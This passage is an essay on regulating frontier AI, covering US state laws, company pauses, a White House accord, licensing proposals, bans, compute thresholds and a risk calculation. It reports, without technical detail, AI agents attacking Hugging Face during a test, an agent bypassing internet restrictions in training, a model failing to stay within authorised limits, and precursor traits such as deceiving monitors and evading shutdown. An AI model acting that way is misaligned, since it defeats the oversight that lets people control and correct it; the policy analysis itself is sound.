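Defenders can answer that the alternative was no standard. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how companies and politicians used competition with China to argue against AI rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters evidently expected state rules to slow companies down rather than make them respectable. Abiri argues that dropping safety rules wouldn't produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That is a good argument against abandoning regulation, but it doesn't show that the present rules restrain anyone. The amended RAISE Act requires much less of developers than the version the legislature first passed.

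The defenders' best evidence is that the laws require records. Normally every three months, regulators will receive summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally, which the public could not otherwise know about. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers in Illinois and New York must report critical incidents within 72 hours, far sooner than in California. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives it to escape monitoring and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

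But the amended RAISE Act counts fewer events as incidents than the 2025 text did. The earlier version covered autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Under the amended Act, losing control of a model is an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A similar attack would have to qualify another way, such as under the rule on deception, and a company's lawyers could argue that it did not.

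The public will also see little of what the companies report. New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records laws, and will publish only anonymised totals, from 2028 and 2029. Buxton could quote the sugar colonies' own registers to show that their enslaved population was shrinking. A campaigner against frontier AI will have the developers' public reports and redacted audits, but not the incident files. New York officials may pass reports to other parts of government, so the records could influence a later law even if its campaigners can't use them.

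### Promises and pauses

Companies have also made rules for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its restraint therefore depends on how fast other companies are moving, and a close race is when a pause would hurt its business most. The state laws would allow a similar retreat, because a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

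OpenAI, by contrast, announced a two-week halt to some of its training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused again in September after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters later reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

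These pauses stopped training, which officials could not order under the three state laws. They also count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But OpenAI chose when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start again. Nobody outside the company can enforce that condition, and such a halt can be short, as the August pause was.

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

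The accord is a clearer example of the legitimation problem than any of the state laws. It gives the companies a president's public approval, and they can abandon its measures without penalty. If the accord does little to reduce the harm, even a small increase in the practice would outweigh the benefit, but it is unknown whether the accord will cause an increase. Trump had supported the industry long before he signed it, so many people may have learned nothing new about his views.

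### Money that came before the rules

Investors put large sums into frontier AI before regulation could have made it respectable. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at $410 billion in 2025. None of the three state laws was in force that year, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August. The spending figure includes ordinary cloud computing, so it overstates investment in frontier models. A government that tried to ban frontier AI at the end of 2025 would still have faced opposition from some of the world's largest companies, which had expensive data centres to protect.

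This makes it unlikely that the new laws created the industry's power, but a practice that is already hard to end can become even harder to end. The four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more in 2026, the first year of state regulation, but customers were also paying for much more AI. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Because spending was already growing so fast, we can't tell from it whether clearer rules encouraged investors.

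The investment might also be less of an obstacle than its size suggests. A slave ship was worth much less without the slave trade, whereas a data centre can run existing models for paying customers even if training more capable ones is banned. A ban limited to new training would therefore leave companies with a business, though it would still hurt those that had borrowed money expecting better models.

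If the laws do entrench frontier AI, we would expect companies to start citing their compliance as a reason not to regulate further. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is an early example, since the bill would have made compliance a defence against claims by the victims of a catastrophe. But OpenAI also supported SB 315, which added an audit and left those claims intact, and that is evidence against entrenchment.

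## Licences, pauses and bans for frontier AI

The three American state laws let a company train a frontier model without first getting permission. A licensing law would require that permission, and a pause or a ban would stop the training. The legitimation problem can arise even under these stronger measures, contrary to what an abolitionist might expect, because a regulator that grants a licence approves the training, and the main ban now before the US Congress would also introduce licences.

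### The case for licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for government control of frontier models. Its 24 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that a model may develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed, that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and that models spread quickly. They thought self-regulation would not be enough. Their options included an authority that could punish developers for breaking safety standards, and "licensing the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

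The word "potentially" leaves open whether a company would need a licence to develop a model or only to deploy it. The difference is large, because a company that needs a licence only for deployment can train whatever it likes and apply when the model is finished, while a licence for development lets officials refuse before the model exists.

American proposals have since gone in both directions. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2938, a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to federal testing. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a bill tracker. The minimum fine would be $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation, however long it lasts.

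President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

A federal bill from October 2026, which echoes proposals by Anthropic, also avoids licences. According to the Iranian agency Mehr News, relaying Reuters and *Politico*, independent evaluators would examine the companies and their models and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a judge to stop the model's release or use, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. No agency could suspend development, deployment or internal use by itself. The federal government would gain a power to stop releases, which the state laws do not provide, but a release would go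 ahead if officials did nothing or could not prove their case in time.

### What a licence gives away

Grotius had no way to make rulers ask permission for a war, because no judge stood above them who could refuse. Companies do have a government above them, so a legislature can forbid training in general and make each developer show why its run should go ahead. (Anderljung and colleagues do not draw this comparison with Grotius.)

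A national licensing office would still be a poor substitute for a neutral judge. It would have no authority over Chinese companies, and its own government would be competing with them. In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An office that answered to him might act less like a court than like a sovereign giving its own captains the kind of commission that van Heemskerck lacked when he took the *Santa Catarina*.

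A licence gives a company a strong permission in at least one respect, because officials have undertaken not to stop it. Legislators decide how much further that permission goes. They could make licences short-term, let the regulator withdraw them without compensation and preserve victims' right to sue. The company would then have little legal claim to continue.

It would do less about public belief. If a regulator refuses half of all applications, people will reasonably trust the models it approves more than they would if it approved everything. A strict regulator therefore does more to legitimise the models it lets through. If its tests are good, that trust is deserved. But the tests for catastrophic risk are new, and a regulator can be strict about the dangers it knows how to measure and still miss a catastrophic one.

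Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, objected to licensing for another reason, that it would concentrate power. Anderljung and colleagues thank him for his comments on their paper, but he criticised it in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a few companies, and any government able to pressure them, would have full access to the most capable models, while everyone else used restricted versions on the companies' terms. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee what people will do with it, and wanted the law to govern harmful uses instead.

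Howard's objection is good against a licence that costs more than a newcomer can pay. It is weaker where the licence covers only training runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, because nearly everyone is already unable to afford the chips for such a run. Concentration can entrench frontier AI, since a handful of licensed companies can lobby together for rules that suit them. But it can also make the practice easier to end, since a government can find five companies much more easily than five hundred, and it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Someone who wants frontier AI to end might therefore accept the concentration he fears, at least for a while, though that would be a mistake if the ban never came.

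### A pause that ends in licences

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place, and set up a licensing system. Sanders's office justified the pause partly by citing the companies' own past promises to stop if they couldn't operate safely (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

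They introduced the bill three weeks later. The House version, H.R. 10538, generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the figure each year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy an unreleased one. Unless the text makes an exception, a company could not even retrain a released model to make it safer.

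The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written the required rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes this as a requirement for government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models. The department could also order a dangerous system offline, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

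So the sponsors want a licensing law of the kind Anderljung and colleagues had considered, in the stronger form that covers development. All large training runs are illegal until the department publishes its rules, and after that a developer that meets them can expect a permit. An abolitionist could complain that writing the rules makes training lawful again.

The pause does have the useful feature that training stays banned if Congress fails to staff the new department. Slave ships, by contrast, would have gone back to sailing without limits if Parliament had failed to renew Dolben's Act. The pause would therefore reverse the usual politics of regulation, since companies would want a large regulator as soon as possible and opponents of frontier AI would have a reason to delay the regulator they had demanded.

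When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, according to a Chinese-language report by HK01. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. Trump could still veto it.

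### What the bans forbid

Other campaigners have asked for a ban without designing the regulator. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among many others. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions are harder to meet than staffing a department, because they depend on the technology's safety and the public's consent. The statement did not specify who would decide when they had been met.

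The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty the following month. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped research towards superintelligence, banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and supervised smaller ones down to 10²². Because the countries would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

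| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence, until its conditions are met | Everything else, with no rules |
| MIRI treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, and smaller runs under supervision |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs | Other advanced systems, licensed after the pause |

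Each ban would leave some AI lawful, but MIRI's limit is low enough to stop companies from training new frontier models. A company that obeyed only the 2025 statement could keep building larger models for years, provided it stopped short of superintelligence.

Grotius's law of nations combined a ban with a permission in much the same way. It forbade poison and exempted soldiers from punishment for killing with the sword. Kings who had agreed to give up poison could feel that they were fighting decently, even though a ban on poison does not imply that the sword is acceptable. A company with a federal licence for a model slightly weaker than superintelligence could similarly say that it had accepted the ban on superintelligence.

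MIRI's treaty has less of this problem, but it would create another that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also has. Companies that trained large models before the treaty could keep using them, while newcomers could not train models to match. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would have a milder form of this effect, because its restriction on deployment covers only unreleased systems.

A national ban also has no force abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Legislators elsewhere may help secure one. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some British legislators want a ban, and that the campaign group ControlAI is working with others to introduce similar bans in their own countries. Such laws would give a government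 something to offer in negotiations, although governments would still have no common judge over them.

### Where superintelligence begins

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. The definition in their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The one in their 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains". Both also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity.

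Suppose a regulator tests a model against people in 100 fields and finds that it does better in 45, equally well in 15 and worse in 40. Under the September 3 wording, the model matches or exceeds people in 60 fields, which is arguably a broad range, so the ban could apply. Under the later wording, only the 45 fields where it exceeds them count, so its developer could apply for a licence. The 2025 statement was aimed at AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a model could lead in 85 fields without meeting that description.

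These counts depend on how the regulator divides up the fields and which people it tests. A model might beat an average adult in 90 fields but the best specialists in only ten. TechRadar points out that computers have been better than people at particular tasks for decades, so officials would have to decide how broad a model's abilities may be. Companies close to the limit would have the money to dispute it and a reason to do so.

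A developer can also cross the line by accident. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a company that aims for 49 fields may find after training that its system has reached 55. The ban would then apply to a system that already exists. The sponsors would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but this works only if officials find it in time and it can still be destroyed.

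A sensible ban therefore needs a margin, and the bill has one, since it would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable.

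This margin is much lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The sponsors say that existing models have hacked into computers and created new viruses, and many current chatbots can deceive someone if a user sets them up to. Taken literally, the ban on precursors might cover most frontier models. But the sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could presumably train an ability out of its model and apply again. In practice, this part of the ban could work like a conduct rule.

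OpenAI prefers an adjustable limit on intelligence and has described raising it gradually as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent prohibition. An adjustable limit would be easier for companies to accept, and it could prevent sudden jumps in ability. But everyone would expect it to rise, and a regulator that left it unchanged for several years would seem to be delaying an increase that was already due.

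### Rules on deployment and rules on training

The advantage of a rule on deployment is that officials can examine a finished model, test whether it helps an amateur make a nerve agent, and take account of where people will use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of the model alone. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. The email provider or the bank has the information needed to stop the fraud, and they are involved only when somebody uses the model.

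But a deployment rule takes effect only after a model has been trained. By the time a company applies for approval, it has spent the money on training, and its investors expect a product. Other companies know the result is possible. Thieves can steal the model, and the company's own staff may already use it. A regulator who refuses approval at this stage is asking the company to write off an asset, which is much harder than telling it not to start.

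Some harm also happens before deployment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a law that applied only once a company released a model to the public would not have covered them. Legislators can partly close this gap by counting internal use as deployment. New York's first bill did this but left out testing.

Rules on training can address the danger earlier, but they have to rely on a guess about a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials usually base the guess on computing power, which they can estimate in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run. A company also can't easily hide a large data centre. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using computing power as an initial way to identify models that needed attention, but warned that better data and new methods can also produce state-of-the-art results.

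Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. Companies could then train a model with that ability without permission under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵. An official can lower the threshold, as H.R. 10538 would allow, but each cut extends a law meant for a few large developers to more universities and ordinary companies, which will object. MIRI's treaty restricts research into better methods for this reason, which makes it far more intrusive than a limit on chips.

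A threshold also implicitly permits whatever falls below it. If the law requires approval at 10²⁵ operations, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ needs none, and its developer can say that Congress considered the matter and drew the line higher. That does little harm if the smaller runs are safe, but the threshold is only an estimate of where the danger begins.

A regulator can combine the two kinds of rule. It can use computing power to decide which developers must submit plans, and then test the finished model before release. Sanders and Casar's bill would do both, as would the fuller version of the licensing scheme that Anderljung and colleagues considered.

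### Twenty training runs

How many more training runs would it take for safer training to make the world no safer? Suppose companies will carry out 20 large runs, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are invented. The chance that all 20 go well is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent:

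1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182

Now suppose that licensing halves the risk of each run, but also reassures investors and the public so much that companies carry out 40:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.182

The safety rules have worked on every single run and have made no difference to the total.

| Policy | Runs | Risk per run | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 20 | 1% | 18.2% |
| Licences halve the risk | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
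| Licences halve the risk and runs double | 40 | 0.5% | 18.2% |
| Ban after ten unregulated runs | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |

This applies the earlier break-even calculation to a rare disaster, and it has the same weakness because it assumes the rise in runs. A licensing system might well reduce the number of runs, since applications take time and some would fail. For licences to double the number, the reassurance they provide would have to outweigh the delay and expense. That is possible, but a critic would need to show where the extra money would come from.

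The last row shows that a ban arriving halfway through reduces the total risk about as much as rules that halve the risk from the beginning. The ban looks better if the danger grows as models become more capable. If the first run has a 0.1 per cent risk, the second 0.2 per cent, and so on up to 2 per cent for the twentieth, the total chance of catastrophe is about 19 per cent. Halving every risk cuts it to 10 per cent, while stopping after ten runs cuts it to about 5 per cent, because the ban prevents the most dangerous runs. People who expect risk to rise like this should be more worried about licences that delay a ban.

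But the risks may not be independent. If ten large runs pass without disaster, we have some reason to think 1 per cent was too high. A hidden flaw in a method that every company uses could also make every run dangerous, and then doubling the number of runs would add less risk than the table implies.

People in the industry disagree widely about the starting figure. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports Sanders and Casar's bill and was speaking for himself, told the sponsors that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome on the present path. If he is right, halving the risk would leave it far too high, whether or not doing so changed the number of runs.

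### Tools for a later ban

The best reply to the legitimation worry is that nobody can enforce a ban without information that only regulation is likely to provide. To stop large training runs, officials must know who owns enough chips to carry them out and how those owners are using the chips.

Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, at least until chips or methods improved a great deal. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, whereas someone with 100 would need almost eight years. It would take years to train the inspectors, agree on how to measure a run and find out how companies cheat, so a government that began only after voting for a ban would start too late.

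Hawley's bill makes part of this connection explicit. It would have the government use its test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, according to the copy of the text on Congress.wiki. The programme would also cover measures, including possible nationalisation, "for preventing or managing the development of artificial superintelligence" if it seemed likely to arise. A company's test results could therefore help the government decide to stop that company.

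The phrase "preventing or managing" leaves both possibilities open, and the tools could serve either. A government can use a register of chips to identify which data centres to close, or which companies to tax and license for the next fifty years. If the register were open only to officials, campaigners could not quote it as Buxton quoted the slave registers.

Most of these tools also do not require licences. A legislature could order companies to report their chips, training plans and accidents without giving any of them permission to proceed. Reporting can reassure people too, but an official who receives a report has not approved anything. An abolitionist can therefore support compulsory reporting with few misgivings and argue instead about licensing, which has the benefit of letting officials refuse permission but also involves them in granting it.

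That combination still looks better for an abolitionist than what American law provides now. A future government that wanted to end the practice could begin by refusing the next application, without a new statute. But a licensing office that had approved every application for ten years would struggle to defend a sudden refusal in court, so the early decisions would matter more than the later ones.

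### People who want frontier AI to continue

The legitimation problem assumes that frontier AI ought to end, which many people deny. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations adapt slowly, and they think people can keep control of it by ordinary means. On this view, rules that make AI respectable are no more worrying than the wiring codes that made electricity respectable, which were meant to help people live with it safely.

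Narayanan and Kapoor also dislike licensing, but for reasons closer to Howard's than to an abolitionist's. They think that confining powerful models to a few companies concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those companies never failing. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks and gathering better evidence about what goes wrong.

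Even Casar does not want to end AI in general. He told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hoped the technology would bring "medical breakthroughs". He would see a licensed model that helped find a drug as a success of the law, and would welcome public trust in that model. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about whether superintelligence is a near and distinct danger that needs its own ban.

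Whether one sees the acceptance of frontier AI as a harm therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models are, and studying past regulations can't settle that. But people who want the technology to continue have their own reason to care about misplaced trust. If the public believes a licensed model is safe and it then causes a disaster, the licence will have made the disaster more likely by making people less careful, and useful systems may be banned along with the dangerous one.
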